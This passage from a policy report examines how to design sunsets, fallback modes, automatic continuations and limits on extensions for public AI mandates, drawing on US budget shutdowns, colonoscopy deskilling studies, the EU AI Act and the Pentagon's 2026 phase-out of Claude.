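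The cars' software did more or less what its designers intended. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure". Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early on, when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. A fallback that is adequate for a small fleet can become inadequate just because the fleet grows.

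Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a district as blacked out, so that its cars send fewer requests. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them. It had in effect been supplying part of the fallback without having agreed to. At a later hearing Waymo apologised, and both sides agreed that companies had relied too much on police and firefighters to move stranded cars, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*.

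When a mandate expires, the surge is certain because every user loses the service on the same day. If the benefits agency's system normally sends 2 percent of claims to officials, their coping easily with those is almost no evidence of how they would cope with all claims. The agency could reduce the surge by sorting claims in advance, so that officials first handle those from people with no other income, while other claimants receive a standard payment for a month.

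### Whether people can still do the work

Many fallback plans assume that staff will take over. It is easy to count them but harder to find out whether they can still do the job. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks.

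*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The comparison covered 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors, each of whom had already done more than 2,000.

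The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4 percent afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were comparable, about 39 of the 648 later patients had adenomas that the doctors missed but would have found before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the markings become less attentive without them.

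The groups may not have been comparable. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, so they did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found the fall in detection, but the groups may have differed in other ways. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which could partly be a return to normal after a few lucky months. Advanced adenomas are the more worrying kind, and the average number found hardly changed.

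A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 came closer to the situation after a lapse, because it removed the AI altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before the AI period and 27.2 percent after it, a difference well within chance. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while using the AI and showed no clear change from their starting level after it was removed, though several of them did few examinations in the last phase.

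Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had time to readjust. If they are right, a drafter could use a wind-down to give staff the same chance. Mori worked on both studies, so they do not come from rival groups. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review by Sánchez (2026), likewise concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

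Both studies probably understate how much skill people lose when an AI system decides alone, a situation neither study measured. The Polish doctors kept doing colonoscopies and had used the AI for only months. A benefits official whose office has left ordinary claims to a system since 2021 has had no practice in that time, and a colleague hired in 2024 may never have decided a claim. The rules will also have changed since 2021.

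The council's engineers will still plan some repairs without the system, which will slow this decay. The council can also compare that unaided work with a record from before the system arrived. The Polish study was possible only because the centres had such a record. The mandate should therefore require a measurement of unaided performance before the system starts, and regular rehearsals afterwards. If unaided performance falls below what the minimum service needs, the council should add staff or training to the fallback well before the sunset.

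### What the EU AI Act requires

Two articles of the European Union's 2024 AI Act cover stopping and backup for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 requires designers to make human oversight possible. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 15 requires a suitable level of robustness, which providers may achieve through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans.

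The Act's rules for most high-risk uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products that already need safety approval from August 2027. The EU has since moved to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

A drafter should not rely on either article to provide a fallback mode. Article 15 permits backup plans but does not always require them, and both articles concern the AI system, whereas a fallback has to protect the people who use the service. A benefits agency could install a system that stops cleanly when someone presses a button and still have no one to pay claimants the next day.

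## Deciding whether anything should continue automatically

A fallback mode takes staff, money and planning. It takes much less to write a rule that lets the old arrangement continue whenever the deciding body misses its deadline. Such a rule prevents an abrupt stop, but it also lets the deciding body put off its decision indefinitely.

American politicians have argued about such a rule for the federal budget since the early 1980s. Most federal agencies depend on appropriations acts that Congress has to pass every year, and it passed all of them on time for only four of the fifty fiscal years from 1977 to 2026. When the acts are late, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that funds agencies at about the old rate. If it passes neither, a funding gap begins. In the shutdown that follows, agencies send most of their staff home and continue only work that protects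 life or property.

An automatic continuing resolution would start temporary funding without a vote. Louk and Gamage (2015), in *Preventing Government Shutdowns*, argue that governments should adopt default budgets of this kind because current federal rules provide no meaningful default.

### How the proposals differ

The Congressional Research Service's *Automatic Continuing Resolutions* (2015) compares three decades of proposals. Most would start automatic funding whenever a funding gap occurs, but some add a condition. One type would apply only if Congress had passed full-year funding the year before, so automatic funding could not run for more than two fiscal years in a row.

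Many bills set the funding level at the lowest of several figures, such as last year's amount, the rate in the latest temporary law, the president's request, or the amount in a bill that one chamber has passed. If the formula includes bills passed by only one chamber, a single chamber could lower the default by passing a bill that never becomes law. Other proposals provide "such sums as are necessary", which sets no limit.

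Most proposals cover everything funded the year before. Narrower ones cover only civilian pay, or only work that brings in revenue. The funding normally stops when Congress passes a budget or the fiscal year ends, but some bills set an earlier date and others continue funding into the following year.

### Military pay in October 2013

Congress has enacted an automatic continuing resolution only once, to cover pay. In late September 2013, with a shutdown days away, the House passed the Pay Our Military Act by 423 votes to 0. The Senate agreed without a recorded vote, and the president signed it on 30 September. It covered members of the armed forces and the civilian staff and contractors whom the responsible departments judged to be supporting them. The funding began on 1 October and stopped on 17 October, when Congress passed a temporary budget.

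The Act was written in a hurry, and the Congressional Research Service found several ambiguities in it. It was unclear whether the money would start again if a second funding gap occurred that year, and whether the rule itself ended with the first gap, at the end of the fiscal year, or on 1 January 2015. No second gap occurred, so nobody had to settle these questions, but a drafter should answer them in the text.

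The choice of whom to pay also affected the bargaining. Unpaid soldiers would probably have been the hardest part of the shutdown for legislators to defend. Congress removed that problem, then let the rest of the government stay closed for 16 days. Nobody can tell whether the shutdown would have been shorter without the Act, but protecting the most sympathetic group reduces the pressure to help everyone else.

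Senators faced a similar choice during the October 2025 shutdown. Most Democrats opposed a Republican bill to pay some federal workers, and it fell short of the 60 votes it needed, according to ABC News' *Senate fails to advance GOP bill that would have provided pay* (2025).

### Bills and votes since 2013

Recent proposals come in three main variants. The simplest continues funding at a flat rate. Senator Ron Johnson's Eliminate Shutdowns Act would have done this for 14 days at a time (Washington Examiner, *Senate votes against proposed legislation to prevent government shutdown*). The Senate blocked it in a 37–61 vote on 29 September 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Rejects GOP Proposal to Permanently Prevent Shutdowns*, 2025). A shutdown began two days later and lasted 42 days.

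A second variant reduces funding in steps. An amendment that the Senate set aside by 52 to 46 in January 2013 would have cut funding by 1 percent after 120 days and by another 1 percent every 90 days after that.

The third keeps funding flat and penalises legislators instead. The U.S. Senate's *Prevent Government Shutdowns Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by James Lankford and Maggie Hassan, would extend funding 14 days at a time until Congress passes a budget. Until then, members could not travel at public expense, except to return to Washington, or use campaign money for official travel. Neither chamber could adjourn for more than 23 hours. Almost all other business would have to wait, but after 30 days the Senate could take up cabinet and Supreme Court nominations.

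Lankford and Hassan introduced the bill in May 2026, after two more funding gaps, one of three days and one of 75 days that affected only the Department of Homeland Security. That month senators voted 99–0 to take up a rule withholding their own pay during shutdowns, and Fox News' *Sen. Lankford proposes bill to avoid government shutdowns* reported that the rule change succeeded. But the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress* (2026) lists no vote on the Lankford–Hassan bill up to 1 December. In August the Senate instead voted 90–6 to pass an ordinary temporary budget running to 11 December (Roll Call's *Funding patch passes Senate to head off fall shutdown* (2026)).

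Congress came closest to enacting a general rule in 1997, when both chambers passed a bill containing one but President Clinton vetoed it. The House rejected later versions by wide margins.

One practical obstacle to automatic funding is an accounting rule. The Congressional Budget Office treats the guaranteed money as new permanent spending, which members would have to offset. It once estimated that an automatic continuing resolution would cost $12.6 trillion. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Better Budget Process Initiative*, which supports automatic funding, argues that the annual budget would shrink by a similar amount, so total spending would hardly change.

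### Hostage-taking or leverage

Shutdowns hurt many people who have no part in the dispute. The Committee cites estimates from Congress's budget office that the partial shutdown of 2018–2019 delayed pay for 800,000 workers and permanently cost the economy about $3 billion. Congress has generally granted federal employees back pay afterwards, so the public pays them to stay at home. During the longer of the two shutdowns of 1995–1996, more than 500,000 companies faced late payments.

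The Committee also argues that automatic continuation would give ordinary members more bargaining power. Party leaders often write a spending package behind closed doors and present it at the last minute, leaving other members a take-it-or-leave-it choice between the package and a shutdown. If last year's funding continued automatically, members could reject a package they thought worse than last year's budget without causing a shutdown. The Committee expects leaders to respond with packages that more members like.

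Both parties have used the threat. In 1999 the House Appropriations Committee observed that Congress had recently used it to try to get tax cuts and lower spending from the president, and that the president had then used it to win higher spending.

Some opponents of automatic funding openly want to keep that leverage. *Lankford-Hassan Prevent Government Shutdowns Act of 2026* (2026), a briefing paper for Democrats, sets out the objections of Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, and calls the deadline "one of the few avenues available to hold the Trump Administration accountable". At a House hearing in July, the Democrat Rosa DeLauro said automatic resolutions were "permission never to finish the process at all" (Roll Call's *Appropriators ponder alternatives to annual shutdown threats* (2026)). Murray and DeLauro are defending the threat that the other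 side calls hostage-taking. Whether it is legitimate depends on what the person using it wants, which a drafter cannot know in advance.

The more general objection is that automatic funding gives a lasting advantage to anyone who prefers last year's budget to the new one. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *An Automatic Continuing Resolution Is Not a Good Solution for Government Shutdowns* makes this case against the Lankford–Hassan bill. Under the bill, a president who wants less spending could veto every appropriations bill without causing a shutdown. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the president would need the support of only a little over a third of one chamber to keep funding at last year's level.

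According to the Center's own figures, the administration proposed cutting funding for the departments of Transportation and Housing and Urban Development by more than 34 percent for 2026, but Congress increased it by nearly 7 percent. Suppose the previous budget was 100. The president wanted about 66 and had to accept about 107, because a veto risked a shutdown. Under automatic funding, a veto would have kept the budget at 100, closer to what he wanted. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, five years at 100 would reduce the departments' buying power to 86 without any member of Congress voting for a cut.

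A president would take this only so far, because presidents also want new things, especially in defence, and automatic funding generally pays only for what already exists. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget thinks this limit would push both sides to resume negotiating. It probably would in most years, but it would do less to restrain a president who cares more about shrinking domestic programmes than about starting new ones.

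A frozen budget also becomes less suitable with time. Ordinary temporary budgets contain special adjustments, such as extra money for food assistance when more families qualify. A freeze gives too little to growing programmes and too much to projects that are nearly finished. Shalanda Young, a former White House budget director, told the July hearing that agencies cannot make big decisions until Congress passes full-year bills.

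The Lankford–Hassan bill also shows how a clause that is harmless for six weeks can become a problem when it has no end date. The bill requires agencies to take "only the most limited funding action" needed to keep a programme going, and to hold back grants that might pre-empt the final budget. The Center says such wording is common in short temporary budgets, where it stops an agency from spending a year's money before Congress has decided the amount. If the 14-day periods kept repeating, a president could use this wording to keep a programme short of money for a year.

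The penalties in the bill fall mostly on Congress. The travel ban also covers the White House budget office, but the president would lose very little. The restrictions would end once Congress had sent the president bills covering the whole government, but a veto would reinstate the restrictions. The penalties would also affect members who want a budget as much as those who are blocking one. Murray doubts that having to stay in town would make the members blocking a budget more reasonable.

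### Did harsher shutdowns produce faster budgets?

Before 1980, agencies in practice continued almost automatically through a funding gap. They cut back a little but mostly kept working, and Congress approved their spending afterwards. In April 1980 and January 1981, Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti issued legal opinions concluding that agencies without appropriations generally had to stop operating. Exceptions covered protecting life and property, closing down in an orderly way, and spending that other laws authorised.

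The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Gaps* (2026) lists all 23 gaps since fiscal 1977. Grouped by period, they look like this:

| Fiscal years | Gaps | Average length in days | Days of gap per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1980 | 6 | 11.0 | 16.5 |
| 1981–1995 | 9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1996–2026 | 8 | 24.8 | 6.4 |

The first two rows support those who want to keep the deadline harsh. After funding gaps began to force offices to close, Congress allowed fewer gaps and usually ended them within three days. Many fell on a weekend, when few offices were open anyway. The Congressional Research Service suggested in 2015 that the more serious consequences might partly explain why gaps became fewer and shorter.

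The last row is much less encouraging for them. Gaps have become rarer still, but some have lasted for weeks. A cliff edge speeds up agreement only while both sides fear it. Since 1995, politicians have several times decided that they could bear a shutdown, or that their opponents would get the blame. The longest gap, at Homeland Security, affected only one department. Confining a lapse to one department makes it easier to bear, and may also make it last longer.

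The first row also gives some reason to doubt that Congress needs the threat of a shutdown to finish a budget. In the late 1970s it faced little such threat and still ended every funding gap within 17 days. An automatic rule would put even less pressure on Congress, though, because it would give agencies a legal guarantee of being paid, which they lacked in the 1970s. We also can't isolate the effect of the opinions from this table, because American politics changed in many other ways over fifty years.

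### Evidence from the states

State governments are a better comparison because their rules differ. Klarner, Phillips and Muckler (2012) treated late state budgets as a measure of gridlock. They argued that a late budget hurts lawmakers politically and personally, and that how much it hurts depends on the state's institutions and politics. They expected lawmakers to compromise more readily where it hurts more, and their data confirmed this. The result suggests that automatic funding would slow agreement, because it removes one of the main harms of a late budget.

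The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget reads the state record differently, concluding that automatic funding makes little difference. It counts twenty states that avoid shutdowns at least partly through automatic funding. In 2018, five of them (25 percent) were late with their budgets, compared with eight of the other thirty (27 percent).

That is too much to conclude from one year. With so few states, the figures would be compatible with a real difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. The comparison also leaves out other reasons for being late. *Late Budgets* (Andersen, Lassen and Nielsen, 2012) found that 23 percent of state budgets from 1988 to 2007 were late, driven by changes in the economy and divided government, in which different parties control the legislature and the governor's office. If the twenty states had less divided government in 2018, they might have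 finished on time for that reason.

Still, the Committee's figures show that automatic funding need not stop a state from budgeting, since all thirteen late states eventually passed a budget. The study by Klarner and colleagues is better evidence about speed, but the quality of a budget matters too. A legislature that fears a shutdown may pass a bad budget on time, which would count as a success if we measured only lateness.

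### Why the objection is stronger for a mandate

Nobody can predict who will prefer last year's figure in a budget dispute. It may be a president who wants cuts or a party that wants to protect a programme from them. But when a mandate expires, its holder nearly always prefers to carry on as before. Continuing the mandate in full therefore consistently favours the holder, the side the sunset was supposed to put under pressure.

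Shrinking the default over time works better for an AI mandate than for a government budget, as long as the cuts fall on the mandate's holder. The 2013 amendment would have rewarded those who wanted less spending, since funding would have fallen further the longer they refused to agree. An AI supplier gains nothing from a shrinking fee.

The best reason to continue a mandate automatically is that the deciding body can miss a date by accident, as the House may have done with the three PATRIOT Act powers in March 2020. If an accidental lapse would endanger people and nobody else is ready to do the work, a month of continuation seems reasonable. A wind-down period is usually safer where new cases can wait, because under automatic continuation the holder keeps accepting them.

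### A schedule that shrinks

Suppose the benefits agency pays its AI supplier $1 million a month. At the sunset, the legislature offers a two-year renewal on stricter terms that would pay $700,000 a month, or $16.8 million in all. The supplier and its allies can block the renewal if they prefer what happens without it. Leaving aside the supplier's costs, this is what it would earn over the same two years by holding out:

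| What continues automatically | Supplier's income if it holds out |
|---|---|
| The full mandate, with no end date | $24.0 million |
| The full mandate, with the cuts from the 2013 amendment | $23.2 million |
| 90, 60 and 30 percent for three months each, then nothing | $5.4 million |

The 2013 cuts would have reduced the fee by only 7 percent after two years, so the supplier would do much better to refuse the reform. Under the steepest schedule, refusing for the whole two years would cost it more than $11 million.

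Even under that schedule, the supplier could gain by waiting three months at $900,000 a month and then accepting the new terms for the remaining 21 months. That would bring in $17.4 million, $600,000 more than accepting at once. The first step's monthly payment therefore has to be lower than under any renewal the legislature is likely to offer. Nobody knows the offer when the mandate is drafted, so it is safer to start low.

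The cuts should not fall mainly on claimants, who still need their claims decided. The original contract can set a lower price per claim for this period, which reduces the supplier's income faster than the service. With the price cut by a quarter, the schedule might be:

| Months after the sunset | Claims the system decides | Claims officials decide | Supplier's monthly fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 20% | $600,000 |
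| 4–6 | 50% | 50% | $375,000 |
| 7–9 | 20% | 80% | $150,000 |
| From month 10 | None | The fallback mode applies | Nothing |

Holding out now earns the supplier about $3.4 million in total, and waiting is never better than accepting $700,000 a month. As in a wind-down, the contract has to require the supplier to keep working at these prices.

The agency must also be able to keep to the schedule. Its officials need to decide a fifth of all claims from the first day and half three months later. If they can't, the legislature will cancel the next step, and the supplier can count on that. So the schedule should be based on how many claims officials have shown they can handle. If that number is very low, the drafter can lower the price further and reduce the AI's share of claims more slowly, but the final date should stay fixed.

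### When continuation is renewal under another name

The schedule meets the two-part test because the legislature can bear each step and the supplier loses more at each one. It would fail the test if it could restart. A legislature might pass a one-week renewal just before the fee falls and then miss the new deadline, which would start the schedule again. To prevent this, the mandate can allow automatic continuation only once in each term, and only a full renewal, for example of at least a year, should make it available again.

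A short period gives no protection if it repeats automatically. The Johnson and Lankford–Hassan bills use 14-day periods, and 26 of these in a row last about a year. A reviewer should work out the longest time the mandate could continue without a vote. If there is no maximum, and the holder keeps its full powers and income throughout, the mandate has in effect been renewed, and the arrangement is only the "soft" sunset described at the start. That may suit a harmless function, though it would be more honest to grant a permanent mandate and require regular reviews.

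Penalties on legislators do not solve this problem. They may make the legislature decide faster, but the two-part test requires the mandate's supporters to lose something, and a supplier loses nothing when legislators have to work through the weekend. A legislature under pressure to finish may even accept worse terms from the supplier.

### Pending applications and expired contracts

A mandate can also continue automatically because of clauses that few people notice. One common type keeps a permit valid while the holder's renewal application is pending. This is fair, since a holder who applied on time should not have to close because the office is slow, but it makes the end date depend on how fast the office works.

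Suppose an office receives 100 renewal applications a year and decides only 80. After five years, 100 applications are waiting, and a new one will wait fifteen months. After ten years the wait will be two and a half years, so a five-year permit that continues until the office decides will last seven and a half. The holders with the weakest cases gain most, because they keep permits that the office would have refused to renew. They also have a reason to file long applications and answer questions slowly.

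A drafter can limit this without punishing holders for the office's delay. The holder should have to file a complete application perhaps nine months before the sunset. While it is pending, the old permit should cover only what the holder was already doing, so that an AI system cannot take on new types of cases. After a fixed time, the declining schedule should begin whether or not the office has decided. This can still be unfair to a good holder when the office is slow, but without the time limit the public carries the whole risk of the delay.

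Supply and labour contracts sometimes provide that the old terms stay in force until both sides sign new ones. This stops an employer from cutting wages, or a supplier from switching off the service, during negotiations. But whichever side prefers the old terms can keep them by declining to sign. If the old contract raised an AI supplier's fee by 3 percent a year and those increases continue, the supplier earns more each year it puts off an agreement. The agency should at least freeze the fee on the day the contract expires.

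Some parts of a mandate should continue automatically and in full, however long the deciding body takes. These include payment of benefits the agency has already awarded, and the audits and rights of appeal that have to outlast the powers. They give the supplier no bargaining power, and without them a lapse would harm people who had no say in whether the mandate was renewed.

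## Limiting extensions and exemptions

Automatic continuation keeps a mandate going when nobody makes a decision. People can also keep it going deliberately, by repeatedly postponing its end a little. An extension moves the end date for everyone, while an exemption keeps the date but lets a particular user or use continue past it.

Extensions and exemptions are hard to refuse because the alternative to a small delay is immediate disruption. Suppose the council no longer wants its repair system. Stopping today would do 50 units of harm through delays and confusion, while running the system for another month would do 5, so the council extends. If nobody uses that month to prepare, the council faces the same choice at the end of it. After ten months, the extensions have done as much harm as stopping at once would have, and the council still faces the disruption. A good rule on extensions changes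 the figures for the next decision, either by forcing someone to prepare or by reducing what the extension covers.

### Rules for granting more time

The holder should not decide on its own extension, and neither should an official whose slow preparation made the extension necessary. If the council's roads department failed to hire engineers, its director has every reason to ask for more time, but someone else should decide whether to grant it.

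Limiting only the number of extensions, or only their length, does little to limit the total extra time. Capping that total works better, as does making each extension shorter than the last. If the first may last six months and each later one at most half as long as the one before, they add up to less than a year however many the council grants. Limits can also apply to the activity allowed during an extension, as when regulators extended the main dollar LIBOR rates but told banks to stop writing new contracts on them.

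As with a wind-down period, the drafter should count all extra time from the original end date, so that a new order cannot restart the period.

Anyone asking for more time should have to show what they promised to do in the time they had, what they finished, what remains and who will do it. The claim that no alternative exists is weak if the applicant never looked for one. An exemption should name the user, the use and the date a replacement will be ready.

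If the deciding body publishes each request and its reasons for granting it, outsiders can compare this year's reasons with last year's. Where the use is secret, the body can at least publish how many exemptions it has granted and when they end.

If a replacement is two weeks late, a strict limit on extensions might needlessly leave people without a service, so a higher body should be able to grant one short final extension. Limits are more likely to hold when a legislature sets them for someone else, as with the six-month cap on ministers' extensions of coronavirus powers.

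### Raising the majority each time

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed another restraint for the emergency powers that governments take after terrorist attacks. A simple majority of the legislature could approve the powers for about two months. A two-month extension would then need 60 percent of the votes, a second would need 70 percent, and any later one would need 80 percent. The powers would therefore end once a sizeable minority thought the danger had passed.

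In a council of 50 members, the successive thresholds would be 26, 30, 35 and 40 votes. A mandate with steady support from 33 members would pass the first vote and one renewal, then end at the second renewal. If each vote required only a simple majority, those 33 could renew it for as long as they held their seats.

The rising threshold also gives a small minority more bargaining power. At 80 percent, any 11 members can end the mandate by refusing to extend it. If the council can tolerate a lapse, the mandate's supporters have to address sceptical members' objections, which is the purpose of the rule. If a lapse would cause sudden, serious disruption, those 11 can extract unrelated concessions, just as a chamber with a veto can. The drafter therefore has to make the consequences of a lapse tolerable before adopting a rising threshold.

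The drafter must also decide how the mandate can be granted again after it ends. If a simple majority can do this the next day, the mandate's supporters will let it lapse and start over. If restoring it takes 80 percent, members who doubt the mandate may keep voting for it because they fear never getting it back, a problem Dziuda and Loeper found in their model. A waiting period of perhaps six months before a simple majority can grant it again would deter supporters from letting it lapse, and would give doubtful members little reason to keep voting for it out of fear.

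A legislature that wants to keep emergency powers can repeal the rule by ordinary majority, unless the rule is in the constitution. In *Self-Defeating Proposals*, Vermeule (2011) was unconvinced by Ackerman's ideas on emergency powers. Even where a national law prevents a council from amending the rule, the rule suits only a few powers, such as an AI system's power to change its own rules. Few people would want 11 members to be able to block a routine service such as pothole detection.

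### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued.

This was a removal by order, since no sunset had arrived. But the department had still set an end date for a tool its staff relied on, and then had to decide how firmly to keep to it.

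On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026) attributes the extra time to Anthropic being one of the few AI companies cleared for classified work. The military used Claude mainly to sift and summarise large amounts of intelligence. A former Pentagon official quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* said Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and had no connection to weapons.

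The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set out the exemption rule in a memo on 6 March. She would consider exemptions only for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Any unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and only Davies could approve it. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) adds that she reserved exemptions for "rare and extraordinary circumstances". Davies also told officials to begin the removal with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence, whereas organisations winding something down tend to start with the easy cases.

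The rule is strong on who decides and fairly strong on proof, but it has two weaknesses. First, it asks for a plan to reduce the risk of using Claude, when a plan to end the unit's reliance on Claude would be more useful. Second, in March the "no viable alternative" test covered much of the department's classified AI work, because until shortly before then Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks. The test could become strict only as replacements arrived. Press accounts of the memo mention no maximum length for an exemption and no duty to publish exemptions.

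The end date was much easier to move than the exemption rule suggests. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes three versions of that date.

| Order | Time allowed | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Six months | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo, 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

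The second memo was almost identical to the first, but it counted the 180 days from its own date and left out the statement that Anthropic was an unacceptable supply-chain risk. A California judge had temporarily blocked one of the department's two legal designations a week earlier, which may explain why officials wanted a new order. They could still have kept the original deadline of 2 September. Instead, every user received 27 more days without asking or showing any need, while a single unit that wanted an exemption had to prove that it had no alternative. The new deadline did not become public until Breaking Defense reported it in the summer.

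Passing the order down the hierarchy took up much of the time. The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. On 9 July, 98 days after the second memo, the Air Force Research Laboratory formally told its contractors to report all use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Some had apparently heard earlier. The laboratory had sensibly set its deadline four weeks early to leave time for paperwork, but a contractor that first heard in July had less than eight weeks to do what the department had given itself 180 days to do. Some contractors did not know which of their programs relied on Claude, because their suppliers had built it in.

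Many users did not want to stop using Claude. In a Reuters story carried by Air Force Times, contractors and officials said it was better than the alternatives. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Some contractors wondered whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this".

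Waiting was a reasonable bet because the government was sending mixed signals. The department was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic right after the February announcement, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In April, sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview, a more powerful Anthropic model released that month. One of them said its use was spreading in the department. The kind of ban on new work that a wind-down period needs would have prohibited this. The agency may have had a good reason, since other organisations with access mostly used the model to find weaknesses in their own software. But it was hard to tell other users to hurry while one of the best-informed agencies was adopting a new Anthropic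 product.

The courts also gave users a reason to wait. The California court struck down one designation on 27 August, the original end date. The removal could continue under a second designation, which the department had made under a different law and which a federal appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend in April. That court upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September, four days before the final deadline (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

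On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that the work on Maven, Palantir's widely used intelligence and targeting system, had moved months before (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had an interest in the removal looking easy, and he did not explain what the 90% measured. It could refer to systems, users or hours of work, and the remaining tenth may have been the hardest to move.

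Officials later confirmed to the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including in operations against Iran, according to a Taiwanese report of 12 October on the BBC's story (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). If the sources are right, the military kept using Claude for between a few days and two weeks after the third deadline. It is not publicly known whether the late users had exemptions or had missed the date. A published count of exemptions would have settled that without revealing anything about the operations.

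The removal took a little over seven months instead of six, a short delay compared with the sunsets described earlier. The users who most wanted to keep Claude had no say in the decision, and the officials who could have granted a long extension wanted the company gone. Anthropic did not make the exit difficult either. The California court recorded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered during the negotiations to help move the department to another supplier. A benefits agency whose managers like the system, and whose supplier refuses to help, can expect a much longer delay.

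### Replacing a supplier and replacing AI

The department lost much of its first two months because it had relied on a single model. On 17 March its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran away from Anthropic's tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By 1 May the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems (Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026)). By then about a third of the original six months had passed, and the new models still had to go through security reviews. Michael himself called relying on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

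A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple. Rebuilding everything around the model took longer, including the instructions, automated tasks and connections that staff had designed for Claude. Joe Saunders, the head of a defence contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The department moved most of its classified work in about half that time. Saunders may have been too pessimistic, or the department may have shortened its reviews. Shortened reviews would be worrying, because skipping safety checks to meet a deadline replaces a visible delay with less visible risks.

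Lauren Kahn, the former official quoted by Scientific American, pointed to another risk of a hurried switch. People who have used one model for months learn where it tends to go wrong, and may keep checking for those mistakes when its successor makes different ones. A drafter can allow a few weeks for running the old and new systems side by side and comparing their answers.

Having several suppliers makes it easier to end a contract with any of them. If the department has a dispute with Google next year, it should need far less than seven months to replace it, and an applicant for an extension will find it harder to argue that no alternative exists. This makes it more credible that one supplier's authority will lapse, but not that AI authority will, because the work stays with AI throughout.

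The Pentagon never tried to give the work back to people, and the little evidence on whether that would have worked is discouraging. One official said that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as searching large sets of data, by hand in Excel, and called the change wasteful. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day in the war on Iran, with AI doing analysis that used to take days. Officers could hardly have kept up that pace without AI. The department would have had to choose fewer targets, a much larger decision than changing software because it affects how the war is fought.

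The removal may not be permanent. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November.

### AI deadlines in France and in US agencies

The French Parliament extended an AI mandate that the police could more easily have done without. A 2023 law on the Paris Olympics let the police test software that checks camera footage of large events for signs of trouble, such as a crowd surge or an abandoned bag. The law ruled out facial recognition and set the trial to end on 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games.

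The official evaluation found uneven results, with the software better at spotting people in forbidden areas than at spotting abandoned objects. Parliament nevertheless tried to extend the trial to March 2027 through a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the bill. Parliament later used a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics to extend the trial to the end of 2027.

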